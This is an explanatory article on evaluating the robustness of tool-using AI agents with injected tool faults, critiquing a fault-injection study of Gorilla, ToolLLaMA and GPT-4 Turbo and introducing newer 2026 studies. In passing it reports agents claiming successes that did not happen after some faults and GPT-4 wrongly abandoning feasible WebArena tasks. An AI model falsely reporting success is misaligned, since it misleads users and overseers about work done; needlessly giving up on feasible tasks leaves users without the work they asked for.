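# Zero-shot testing of tool-using AI agents in their recommended setup as a measure of inherent robustness

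## What the test design is and why researchers use it

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software it can operate, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. A program called the harness gives the model its instructions and list of tools, runs the calls the model writes, returns the results and decides when to stop. Tools fail in ordinary use when servers time out, databases return damaged records or providers withdraw services. An agent's robustness is how well it completes tasks despite such failures. A common way to measure it is fault injection, in which the tester deliberately replaces some tool results with errors or damaged data, or removes tools.

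In many robustness studies of tool-using agents, researchers test each model as its developer released it, with no added training and no worked examples. They connect it to the tools through the prompt format and interface that the developer documents for it (the recommended setup). They then treat the result as a measure of the model's inherent robustness, meaning its robustness before anyone adds training or a defence aimed at the tested fault. Whether a score supports that interpretation depends on exactly what the researchers ran.

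### One tool call from definition to result

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes each stage of a weather lookup. The application sends the model the user's question, "What's the weather in San Francisco?", and the definition of one tool. The definition contains a name (get_weather), a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema, which formally describes the inputs the tool accepts. Here the only input is a required text field for the location. The model outputs a structured call that names get_weather and fills the field with "San Francisco, CA", then stops. The application runs the lookup, gets "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and sends a second request containing the conversation so far and the result, which is tagged with the call's identifier. The model then writes its reply to the user.

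Longer tasks repeat the cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the harness keeps running calls and returning results as long as the model ends its turns with a tool call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, refuses, or reaches its text limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same procedure into five steps. In both accounts, the model receives the tool's definition and the text that comes back, but it neither runs nor receives the tool's code.

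Faults are easy to inject because the tester only has to change the text that the harness returns to the model, for example to a time-out message, a temperature of 900 degrees or an empty reply. The test examines what the model writes next. It may repeat the call, try another tool, tell the user that the lookup failed, or invent a plausible temperature. The harness also affects the result. If it silently retries a failed call twice before passing on the error, most short outages never reach the model, and the agent looks more robust although the model is the same.

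Testers can give a model its tools in two ways. With native function calling, the tester passes the tool definitions through the developer's own interface, which returns structured calls. With prompt-based tool calling, the tester writes the definitions and the call format into the prompt and extracts the calls from the model's text. Both methods put text into the model, so the main difference is who wrote that text and whether the model was trained on it. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) "in a syntax the model has been trained on". Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that its interface builds a system prompt from the definitions, some formatting instructions and the user's own prompt. The part Anthropic adds is 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 313 for the older Opus 4.1. Qwen's *Function Calling*, written for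 Alibaba's Qwen3 models, describes function calling as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering".

### Two meanings of zero-shot

In writing about prompts, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. In writing about training, it means that the model has had no training on the test's own tasks or faults. A model fine-tuned on thousands of simulated time-outs and then tested on time-outs with no examples in its prompt is zero-shot only in the first sense. An off-the-shelf model given three sample calls in its prompt is zero-shot only in the second.

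In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) ran 24 models on tasks that require real web services, to assess "intrinsic tool calling capabilities without task-specific fine-tuning". The models included Hammer2 and watt-tool-8B, which their makers had fine-tuned for tool calling in general. "Zero-shot" in this sense means only that a model was not trained for the particular test.

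The recommended setup can conflict with the rule against examples. Anthropic offers an optional field for sample inputs, which the interface adds to the prompt, and suggests using it for tools with complicated parameters. OpenAI advises developers to include examples and edge cases where a failure keeps recurring, but warns that examples may harm reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Following such advice may put worked examples in the prompt, so a tester who forbids them may not be running the model in its recommended setup.

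The absence of training is harder to verify because outside testers cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. "Inherent" robustness can therefore only mean robustness that was present when the developer released the model. Developers train models heavily on tool use. Anthropic, for example, publishes definitions for a few common tools, including a command line and a file editor. It says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these definitions, and that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably and "recovers from errors more gracefully" than with custom tools that do the same job. Anthropic sells the model and gives no figures to support this claim. If the claim holds, a tester can change a robustness score by replacing Anthropic's command-line tool with a custom one, without changing the model, and some of the robustness that a study calls inherent comes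 from training on particular tools.

### What developers recommend

All three developers encourage users to use the native interface. Qwen's *Function calling*, a guide to the company's hosted models, recommends passing tools in the request's dedicated field and offers a system message template for people who need direct control. Anthropic used to have Claude users write the tools into the prompt. When the company replaced that format in 2024, its *Legacy tool use* warned that the old format was "not optimized for Claude 3" and might perform worse.

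The advice covers more than the choice of interface. Anthropic calls detailed tool descriptions by far the most important factor in performance and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and Qwen sets its limit at 20. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode that forces every call to match the schema, which prevents one class of error. For reasoning models, OpenAI and Qwen both tell developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back along with the tool results. A benchmark cannot always follow this advice. For example, one that tests whether agents can navigate hundreds of tools deliberately exceeds the limit of 20.

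Recommendations also change between versions of a model. For Qwen3, Qwen recommends the Hermes format and a matching parser, the component that extracts tool calls from the model's text. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.6 names a different parser, qwen3_coder, in its instructions for running the model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, supports tool calling only through the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces, while GPT-5.6 also supports it through the older one. Two generations of one family, each tested in its recommended setup, may therefore differ in setup as well as in the model itself.

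Documentation can also be wrong or easy to misread. In *Stable tool calling for Qwen 3.5 27B/35B on vLLM*, allanchan339 (2026) blames the officially recommended parser for failed calls on a private installation. The parser searched for text patterns, and a less-than sign inside program code was enough to break the match. Another parser handled the same text. This is one user's account on a personal blog, but it describes a specific mechanism, and a benchmark would count every call lost that way against the model. Qwen's platform also hosts GLM models, which, according to the Chinese edition of Qwen's *Function calling*, return no tool calls unless the request switches on an option that is on by default only for GLM-5.3. A tester who missed that line would record a complete failure of tool use and might attribute it to the model.

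### Why researchers test this way

The main argument for the recommended setup is that it lets each model work in the format its developer trained it on. Models use different chat templates, the patterns that mark who is speaking in a conversation, and Qwen calls it crucial to use the designated one. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* explains that both models were trained to use tools in the middle of their reasoning. An unfamiliar format can itself cause failures. For example, some versions of ReAct, a widely used prompt pattern in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions, rely on stop words that tell the harness where to cut the text. Qwen advises against such templates for reasoning models, because a stop word may appear inside the reasoning and disrupt the tool call. Imposing that template on every model would lower Qwen3's score for a reason that has little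 to do with how it handles tools. This argument rests on developers' statements about their own products, and experiments are needed to measure how much the format changes scores.

A test with custom tools and native function calling also resembles deployment. Companies that build on a model usually start from the documented interface, and Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define themselves. However, a careful company also adds its own safeguards. Qwen, for example, tells developers to give each step a time limit and to prepare a fallback message for failures. The test omits such safeguards, which suits a study of the model but may understate the robustness of a finished product.

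Researchers also use this design to limit the tester's own influence on the results. In *MCPVerse*, a benchmark of 250 tasks with more than 550 real tools, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose a simple pipeline over agent frameworks such as ReAct. They argue that those frameworks often depend on sophisticated prompt engineering, which "can obscure the model's intrinsic abilities". Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) reason similarly in *AgentHarm* about a different kind of robustness, the refusal of harmful requests. They prompt the model directly, return tool results in a simple loop and leave out complex scaffolding (additional prompts and control logic around the model) because it "may enhance both the capability and robustness of the agent". Prompt engineering can also make comparisons between models unfair. If a tester spends a week on the prompt for one model and an hour on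 the prompt for another, the results partly reflect the difference in effort.

A simple setup is not necessarily neutral, however. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that encourages successful tool calls and made exceptions for individual models, while Lei and colleagues obtained some of their scores through prompt-based calling. A simple setup may also differ from the recommended one. Researchers who want to avoid tuning have reason to use one plain loop and one prompt for every model, but if they also want to respect each model's training, they have reason to use a different setup for each. Keeping the loop and task text constant while varying only the tool interface is a compromise between these aims. Researchers who do this should state it, because it determines which comparisons the scores allow.

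Finally, a zero-shot score provides a baseline for measuring the effect of later training. Zhang and Zhu first tested open models in their default configurations, then fine-tuned six models on their own training data and reported each gain over the original, such as a rise from 53.2 to 97.8 in tool selection for one small Qwen model. They divided the data by web service, so a significant portion of the services in the test never appeared in training. This is the most reliable use of a zero-shot score because it compares the same model before and after training. However, the gain reflects everything the model learned in training, which may include the test's preferred answer format as well as skill with tools.

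### Three measures of robustness

A fault-injection study measures each agent's success rate without faults (the clean score, C) and with them (the disturbed score, D). Researchers may report robustness as D itself, as the drop in points, C − D, or as the retention ratio, D / C. The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first.

| Agent | Clean score | Disturbed score | Drop in points | Retention ratio |
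|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 0.80 |
| B | 60 | 51 | 9 | 0.85 |
| C | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

Agent A completes the most tasks under faults, so anyone choosing an agent for an unreliable environment should pick A. Yet A loses twice as many points as B and keeps a smaller share of its clean performance. The two relative measures rank B and C differently, because C loses fewer points but B keeps a larger share.

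The drop can make weak agents look more robust than they are, because an agent that solves 10 per cent of tasks cannot lose more than 10 points. The retention ratio corrects for this but is unstable for weak agents. If an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks when every tool works, two lucky successes under faults move its ratio by 0.2. Retention also differs from the share of originally solved tasks that the agent still solves. Language models vary from run to run, so B's 51 successes may include tasks that it failed when every tool worked. To measure that share, researchers have to match the two runs task by task.

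All three measures are affected by how many faults an agent encounters, which depends on how many tool calls it makes. If the tester corrupts each tool result with a probability of 10 per cent, an agent that makes three calls per task encounters at least one fault in 27 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.9³), while an agent that makes ten calls does so in 65 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The agent that makes fewer calls will look more robust even if both handle each fault equally well. That difference is an artefact if the study is about recovery from faults, but a merit if it is about finished work.

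### What a score can be attributed to

All these figures belong to agents, that is, to models in setups. The claim that researchers usually want to make is about models. A simple statistical model shows what stands between the two:

score = model effect + setup effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is what the model contributes regardless of setup. The setup effect is what the prompt, interface and harness contribute regardless of model, for example through silent retries. The interaction is the extra gain or loss from a particular pairing, such as a model running in the call format its developer trained it on. Noise covers variation between runs and chance in which tasks the benchmark contains.

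Now suppose that agent A is model A in the setup its developer recommends, and agent B is model B in its own. Their disturbed scores were 72 and 51, a gap of 21 points. Suppose further that somebody had also run each model in the other's setup, and that noise is negligible:

| Disturbed score (invented) | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 58 |
| Model B | 65 | 51 |

Model A leads by 7 points in either setup, and setup A adds 14 points with either model. The setup therefore accounts for two thirds of the 21-point gap between the agents, and a study that credited the whole gap to model A would overstate its advantage threefold.

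A tester who runs each model only in its own setup gets two of the four scores, the 72 and the 51, which are consistent with many values of the other two. If model A also scored 72 in setup B, and model B also scored 51 in setup A, the models would account for the whole gap. If model A scored 40 in setup B and model B scored 45 in setup A, then A would win by 27 points in setup A and lose by 11 in setup B, so which model is more robust would depend on the setup. Running more tasks or repeating runs would only reduce the noise in the two known scores. To get the missing scores, the tester has to run each model in the other's setup.

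Running both models in the same harness with the same prompt removes part of the difficulty, because the setup effect is then equal for both and cancels out of the comparison. The interaction between model and setup remains, since the shared format may suit one model better. Running every model in at least two setups gives an estimate of how large this interaction is, but it takes at least twice as many runs.

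Relative measures use each agent as its own control, but they only partly correct for differences in setup. A setup's effect cancels in the drop if it adds the same number of points with and without faults, and in the retention ratio if it multiplies both scores by the same factor. But the setup features that matter most for robustness act mainly when something fails, so their effect doesn't cancel. For example, if agent B had a harness that retries silently, its disturbed score might rise from 51 to 57 while its clean score stayed at 60. Retention would then rise from 0.85 to 0.95 without any change to the model.

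Studies should also quantify noise. With 100 tasks per condition and independent runs, the standard error of the difference between scores of 72 and 65 is about 6.6 points. Model A's 7-point advantage in the table would then be barely larger than its standard error, so a careful study would not report it as established.

A specialised model usually differs from a general one in its base model, its additional training and the call format that this training taught it. If a fine-tuned model in its own format retains more of its clean score than a general model in its recommended setup, any of these three differences could be the cause. Researchers can isolate the training's effect under given conditions by testing the same base model before and after training, in the same setup and with the same faults. They need a separate test to find out whether the benefit extends to a held-out disturbance,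 a kind of fault that the training never contained.

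## A fault-injection study of Gorilla, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 Turbo

In *Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 paper for a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Lewandowska tested three models. She ran them zero-shot, each with its recommended prompts and tool interface, "to assess their inherent robustness without specialized training" on her injected faults. Gorilla-7B and ToolLLaMA-7B are small open models that their makers fine-tuned for tool use, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is a large general model. With faults in 30 per cent of tool calls, GPT-4 Turbo kept 82 per cent of its fault-free score, ToolLLaMA 69 per cent and Gorilla 64 per cent.

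The paper is useful because it describes the design plainly, but it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. Its clean scores are well above earlier results on the same benchmarks, and it omits most details of the setups. All three models date from 2023, so even accurate figures would be of little use for judging current agents.

### The faults and the injector

Lewandowska added faults to two existing benchmarks. ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), contains requests that an agent answers by calling real web services through their programming interfaces (APIs). *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of working websites, including a shop and a forum, where an agent completes tasks by clicking and typing. Lewandowska reports using 2,347 tasks from ToolBench and 812 from WebArena.

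The injected faults fall into three classes. Execution errors, such as time-outs and HTTP 404 and 500 errors, prevent a tool from returning valid output. Semantic anomalies are results that arrive normally but are unusable or implausible, such as an empty reply, text in the wrong data format or a negative price. Environmental non-stationarity covers changes in the tools themselves, as when a service disappears for good or starts to behave differently.

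The injector sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts each call with probability δ, the fault rate. For each intercepted call, it picks a type of fault using a fixed set of probabilities, λ, and returns an invented result instead of the real one. For example, if time-outs have a weight of 0.3 in λ, 30 per cent of the injected faults are time-outs. Other calls reach the tool as usual. The main experiment uses δ = 0.3, but Lewandowska does not report the values of λ.

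In the published algorithm, the injector decides at random on each call whether to cause a fault, and it doesn't record which tools it has removed. A tool that is meant to be permanently unavailable therefore has a 70 per cent chance of working on the next call. If an agent tried each call up to three times, all three attempts would fail only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). Retrying is therefore an effective response to every fault in the study, including those meant to test whether an agent can adapt to permanently losing a tool.

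Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, reported in *StableToolBench*. They switched off up to half of a set of working ToolBench tools and returned one fixed error message whenever an agent called them. The tools stayed off, so the agent had to find another way or give up. Pass rates fell considerably as the share of disabled tools grew. Lewandowska's classes cover many more of the ways tools fail in practice than this one kind of fault does. However, she does not explain what some of these faults look like in WebArena, where the agent's actions are clicks and keystrokes and there is no data format to break.

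### What the four metrics count

The robustness-adjusted success rate is the same as the disturbed score. The recovery rate is the share of injected faults from which the agent recovers, for instance by identifying the fault and taking a plausible next step. An agent can recover in this sense and still fail the task.

Error identification accuracy is how often the agent's reasoning correctly names the type of fault. An agent that calls tools without writing out its reasoning cannot score on this metric, however well it handles the fault. The unrecoverable failure rate is the share of tasks in which the agent enters an endless loop, crashes or produces nonsense after a fault. Lewandowska does not say whether people, a program or another language model judged which steps were plausible and which output was nonsense.

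### Results as the fault rate rises

The drops and retention ratios below follow from the scores that Lewandowska reports for δ = 0.3.

| Model | Clean score | Disturbed score | Drop in points | Retention ratio | Recovery rate | Unrecoverable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-7B | 71.2 | 45.3 | 25.9 | 0.64 | 28.1 | 41.5 |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 75.8 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 0.69 | 35.7 | 34.2 |
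| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5 | 68.9 | 15.6 | 0.82 | 59.4 | 18.3 |

The models rank in the same order on every measure, so the choice between drop and retention does not matter here. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over ToolLLaMA grows from 8.7 points without faults to 16.8 with them. Lewandowska describes Gorilla's performance as "nearly halved", which overstates a loss of 36 per cent.

She also varied the fault rate:

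| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | Retention at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-7B | 71.2 | 58.7 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 0.45 |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 75.8 | 65.4 | 58.9 | 52.1 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5 | 78.2 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 0.69 |

The decline, which Lewandowska calls nearly linear, is roughly linear from δ = 0.1 upwards but steeper before that. Gorilla, for example, loses 12.5 points between δ = 0 and 0.1, then 7.5 points between 0.1 and 0.2. Lewandowska suggests developers could use such a curve to choose a model for a service with a known error rate. This would work only if the real errors were similar to the injected ones in type and duration.

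The agents encountered different numbers of faults. At δ = 0.3, Gorilla took an average of 6.8 steps per task, ToolLLaMA 6.5 and GPT-4 Turbo 5.1. If every step is a tool call, Gorilla encountered about 2.0 faults per task and GPT-4 Turbo about 1.5. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's advantage may therefore come from making fewer calls. This effect is hard to separate from better fault handling, because an agent that handles a fault badly also needs more steps afterwards. Without faults, the averages were closer, at 4.2 steps for Gorilla, 4.5 for ToolLLaMA and 3.8 for GPT-4 Turbo.

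Gorilla's unrecoverable failure rate of 41.5 per cent is larger than its drop of 25.9 points. If faults never turned a failure into a success, at least 15.6 points of that rate come from tasks that Gorilla would have failed anyway. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 Turbo is 2.7 points. The unrecoverable failure rate therefore partly reflects how often an agent fails when its tools work.

The recovery rates are also surprisingly low given how many tasks the agents finished. If every fault that Gorilla failed to recover from ended the task, each step would carry a 21.6 per cent risk of failure (0.3 × 0.719), and Gorilla would finish a task of 4.2 steps only 36 per cent of the time (0.784^4.2). It kept 64 per cent of its clean score. The same calculation predicts 61 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, which kept 82 per cent. The estimate is rough because tasks vary in length, but it implies that the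 agents finished many tasks despite failing to recover from a fault. Some of those faults may have hit calls that the task did not need.

ToolBench's scoring rules could also explain part of the difference. Under the pass rule of Qin and colleagues, an agent passes a task if it tries all the available tools, receives nothing useful and gives up. This is reasonable when services are down through no fault of the agent, but in a fault-injection test it could count an abandoned task as a success, and more faults would make this more common. Lewandowska does not say whether she kept this rule.

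Recovery also varied with the class of fault:

| Recovery rate (%) | Gorilla-7B | ToolLLaMA-7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution errors | 31.5 | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| Semantic anomalies | 15.2 | 25.7 | 52.1 |
| Environmental non-stationarity | 12.8 | 21.4 | 43.5 |

Execution errors are probably easiest because an error code is explicit, while an agent has to check a result to notice an impossible price. Lewandowska takes the low figures for non-stationarity as a sign that agents cannot adapt when their set of tools changes, but her algorithm never makes a change permanent, so it does not support that reading.

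These figures also conflict with the overall recovery rates. Each overall rate should be an average of the three rates in its column, weighted by how often each class occurred. Execution errors would have to make up between 79 and 82 per cent of Gorilla's faults to produce its overall rate of 28.1 per cent, but between 53 and 71 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's to produce 59.4 per cent. Yet the injector is supposed to use the same probabilities for every model. Lewandowska may have averaged the two sets of figures differently, but she does not mention it. GPT-4 Turbo leads in all three classes, so it would still come first under any mix of faults that was the same for every model.

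### Three models with different preparation

The phrase "without specialized training" applies only to the injected faults. Gorilla and ToolLLaMA were both trained specifically to use tools, though in very different ways.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to write calls to machine-learning libraries. Their data covered 1,645 API calls from three public collections of models, with ten synthetic user requests for each. Every training conversation had one request and one reply, so Gorilla learned to write a single call, and its training included no tool outputs. Running the calls was "not a focus" of the work. Patil and colleagues used "zero-shot" in their own sense, to mean a prompt without retrieved documentation. In that setting, Gorilla chose the right call for 59 per cent of requests about one collection, TorchHub, against 39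 per cent for GPT-4.

Gorilla's makers therefore documented no setup for the multi-step tasks in both of Lewandowska's benchmarks. Qin and colleagues concluded that Gorilla "cannot be generalized to our ToolBench dataset" because the tasks involve several tools and steps of reasoning. To test Gorilla on ToolBench, Lewandowska needed a loop that returns results to the model and asks for another call, but she does not describe one. The "recommended" setup was presumably her own, and Gorilla's low recovery rate may show how a model behaves in a format absent from its training.

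ToolLLaMA's training was much closer to the test. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on 126,486 solved requests from ToolBench, with solutions that ChatGPT had found by calling live services. They kept separate requests for testing. According to Guo and colleagues, the full test set has 1,100 requests, less than half of the 2,347 that Lewandowska used. She does not say where the rest came from. If ToolLLaMA was trained on them, its score was not zero-shot even with respect to training.

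ToolLLaMA also owes most of its ability on this benchmark to its specialised training. Qin and colleagues tested Vicuna and Alpaca, two LaMA models fine-tuned for general conversation, and both failed every ToolBench request despite extensive prompt engineering. Their retention ratios would be undefined, at zero divided by zero. ToolLLaMA's "inherent" robustness therefore includes whatever it learned from the ToolBench solutions, which may well contain failed calls because live services sometimes fail.

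GPT-4 Turbo received its tools through native function calling, a format OpenAI trains its models to use. As far as is publicly known, it was not fine-tuned for either benchmark. The study therefore compares a large general model in a familiar format, a small model trained on one of the benchmarks, and a small model trained for a different task. Lewandowska attributes GPT-4 Turbo's lead on semantic anomalies partly to stronger reasoning. She may be right, but the models also differ in size, base model, training data and call format, and she did not vary any of these separately.

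Nor does the phrase "recommended setup" identify a single setup for ToolLLaMA. Qin and colleagues ran it in two ways. With ReAct, the model follows a single path. With their own method, a tree search, the model can abandon a path that is going badly, and the harness then returns to an earlier point and asks for a different step. They state that ToolLLaMA works with either. Their pass rates on ToolBench were:

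| Pass rate (%) | ReAct | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 |

Tree search adds 13.9 points for GPT-4 and 37.7 for ToolLLaMA, which reduces the gap between the models from 28.2 points with ReAct to 4.4. The measured difference between the models therefore depends heavily on the setup used to compare them. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller gains on their stabilised version of the benchmark, where tree search raised GPT-4 Turbo from 53.1 to 60.6 and ToolLLaMA from 33.9 to 46.6.

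The choice of method matters even more when tools fail, because going back to try something else is a way to recover, and with tree search the harness does part of that work. Lewandowska does not say which method she used, so her figure of 52.1 for ToolLLaMA could reflect the model alone or the model with the harness helping it recover.

### What fine-tuning on injected faults changed

Lewandowska then trained ToolLLaMA to recover from faults. Each training example consists of a situation, a tool call, an injected faulty result and a good next action, which may come from an expert or a program. The training minimises

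total loss = standard loss + α × recovery loss

where the standard loss measures errors on successful runs, the recovery loss measures how far the model's next action is from the good one, and α sets the weight of the recovery examples. She calls this adversarial fine-tuning. As an alternative that needs no training, she tried a prompt that tells the model to reason about a tool's output before it continues.

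| ToolLLaMA-7B | Disturbed score | Recovery rate | Unrecoverable failure rate | Error identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.1 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 40.1 |
| With reasoning prompt | 55.8 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 55.3 |
| After fine-tuning on faults | 62.3 | 51.8 | 22.1 | 68.9 |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper because it starts from one model and changes one thing at a time. Fine-tuning raised the disturbed score by 10.2 points. The prompt raised it by 3.7 points, more than a third as much, without changing the model's weights. ToolLLaMA's inherent robustness is therefore 52.1 or 55.8, depending on the prompt. The extra instruction might also have helped GPT-4 Turbo, but Lewandowska reports no such test.

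The prompt had its largest effect on error identification accuracy, which rose by 15.2 points. Part of that rise comes from how the metric works, since a model told to discuss each result has more chances to name the fault. ToolLLaMA's training format already includes a written thought before each call, so the new instruction may mainly have directed that thought towards the tool's output. If so, the model's behaviour did improve, but because of the prompt's wording.

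Lewandowska gives no clean score for the fine-tuned model, although she must have run it without faults, because she reports that it took 4.7 steps per task in that condition. Without this score, readers can't tell how much of the gain is robustness, or whether the small fine-tuned model retains more of its performance under faults than GPT-4 Turbo. If the clean score stayed at 75.8, the model's retention ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.82, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's. If the training also made the model better at ordinary tasks and raised its clean score to 85, retention would be only 0.73. The two models would have equal retention if the fine-tuned model's clean score were 76.4, less than one point above its score before fine-tuning.

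The paper also describes no separation between training and test faults, and both seem to come from the same injector. If the injector writes its time-out messages from a few templates, the model could learn a matching response to each template. It would then do well in this test but gain little when a real service failed with an unfamiliar message. The fine-tuned model needed 25.5 per cent more steps under faults, compared with 44.4 per cent before training. Lewandowska takes this as evidence of more direct recovery, but memorised responses would also save steps. Testing the model on faults not used in training could distinguish the two explanations.

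For the same reason, the fine-tuned model's score of 62.3 is not comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 68.9 as a measure of general robustness. The fine-tuned model was trained on these kinds of fault and, as far as anyone knows, GPT-4 Turbo was not. A developer who expected exactly these faults could still compare the two scores to decide which agent to deploy.

### Clean scores against earlier results

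Lewandowska does not report ToolBench and WebArena separately, which hides a serious problem. When Zhou and colleagues introduced WebArena, their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41 per cent of the tasks, while people completed 78.24 per cent. Suppose that GPT-4 Turbo did equally poorly on WebArena in Lewandowska's study and solved every single ToolBench task. Its combined score would be

(2,347 + 0.1441 × 812) / 3,159 = 78.0 per cent

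which is still below the 84.5 per cent that she reports.

*AgentOccam* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.5 per cent on WebArena in a replication of the original agent and 43.1 per cent in a redesigned one. Even with the higher score, it would need to solve about 99 per cent of the ToolBench tasks to reach 84.5 per cent overall. Qin and colleagues measured 71.1 per cent for GPT-4 on ToolBench, with tree search. If Lewandowska gave the two benchmarks equal weight, GPT-4 Turbo would need 69 per cent on WebArena even with a perfect ToolBench score. For comparison, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9 per cent on WebArena-Verified, a later edition with the same number of tasks, for an agent trained specifically to operate computers.

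Gorilla's clean score is even harder to explain. Gorilla was trained to write one API call, so it could plausibly have failed every WebArena task. In that case, it would have had to solve 96 per cent of the ToolBench tasks to reach 71.2 per cent overall. The scores might describe ToolBench alone, which would make them less extreme, but ToolLLaMA's 75.8 would still exceed the 66.7 that its developers obtained with tree search under the same conditions as GPT-4. Different tasks or a more lenient evaluator could explain that gap, but Lewandowska does not describe the tasks or the evaluator in enough detail to check.

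The prompt also affected GPT-4's score on WebArena. GPT-4 scored 14.41 per cent without a hint to stop when a task seems impossible, and 11.70 per cent with it. With the hint, it wrongly gave up on 54.9 per cent of the feasible tasks. Both prompts contained two worked examples, so the benchmark's original setup was not zero-shot in the prompting sense.

Lewandowska's description of the benchmark also contains an error. She says the 812 tasks cover a shop, a content management system, a forum and a map. This leaves out GitLab, the software development site, which accounts for 180 of the tasks in the breakdown in *WebOperator* (2025). Either she used fewer tasks than she states or she listed the sites incorrectly.

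The "clean" runs on ToolBench may also have included failed calls. Guo and colleagues sent calls to its services in early 2024 and found that only 44.4 per cent succeeded, mostly because services were unavailable and sometimes because access was not authorised. They therefore built a virtual server with stored and simulated replies. Lewandowska mentions no such server. If she used the live services and they failed at the same rate, then 56 per cent of calls failed before she injected any faults, and at δ = 0.3 the total would rise to 69 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.444). Her retention ratios would then compare two levels of unreliability. The failure rate in her runs may have been lower, because Guo and colleagues checked services across the whole collection, not only those that the test tasks need.

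### Missing details and internal inconsistencies

The paper gives no prompts, exact model versions, step limit or description of the harnesses, so other researchers can't reproduce its setups or check whether they were the recommended ones. It also reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. If Lewandowska ran all 3,159 tasks in every condition, the standard error of the 3.7-point gain from the reasoning prompt would be about 1.3 points, so chance in the choice of tasks would matter little. If she ran only 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the gain could be due to chance. Neither figure includes the variation from rerunning the same task with different random faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another fault-injection study, measures consistency over repeated runs as well as tolerance of faults.

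Lewandowska also sorts the agents' failures into six types and gives each as a percentage of injected faults. Incorrect diagnosis is the most common at 24.1 per cent, followed by cascading failure (21.8), ignoring the error and proceeding (18.3), endless loops (15.4), claiming a success that did not happen (12.7) and stopping with a correct explanation (7.7). These percentages add up to 100, but she also reports that the agents recovered from between 28 and 59 per cent of the faults, so the percentages probably refer to unrecovered faults only. In that case the agents claimed a success that did not happen after roughly 7 or 8 per cent of all faults.

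The endless loops are hard to reconcile with the published fault-injection algorithm. She defines them as repeating exactly the same failed action, but with δ = 0.3, the algorithm would inject faults into all of five identical calls only 0.24 per cent of the time. Perhaps the injector kept some faults in place, contrary to the algorithm. Agents may also have been stuck on ToolBench services that really were down, in which case the table lists natural failures as injected ones.

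Several of Lewandowska's references do not appear to fit the claims she cites them for. She lists a 2023 work by Creswell and others among the closest earlier studies of failures in tool use, but its title concerns logical reasoning. She cites a paper on forecasting with tabular time series for the claim that benchmarks assume perfectly reliable tools. She compares her evaluation under faults to a paper on how multimodal models forget earlier tasks. She also credits Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, to Shi and others, whereas Zhou and colleagues credit it to Deng and others. These errors do not directly affect her measurements, but they weaken her account of what earlier studies left undone, which already omits the experiment in which Guo and colleagues disabled ToolBench's tools.

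## Current general models under the same injected faults

Two studies from 2026 inject faults into the tools of much newer models, and their results seem to conflict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) reports that most models perform almost as well when tools fail. In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), seven models solve an average of 98 per cent of tasks without faults, but only 46 per cent when the tool's output is damaged.

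Each study tested all its models with the same procedure and no extra training, so their comparisons between models are cleaner than Lewandowska's. Their results conflict mostly because the faults differ. The injector published with the Princeton study repairs most of the faults it injects before the agent sees them, while ToolRobustBench gives the model a damaged result and no chance to call the tool again.

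### How the Princeton study measures robustness

Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency over repeated runs, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Like ReliabilityBench, their study combines repeated runs with injected faults. They count 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, but GPT-5.2 appears twice, once in a "medium" version that they class as a reasoning model.

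The Princeton group tested the agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer, for instance by changing a booking, and must follow a written policy. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The group used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, code or file handling, and each has one short correct answer. The group used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set.

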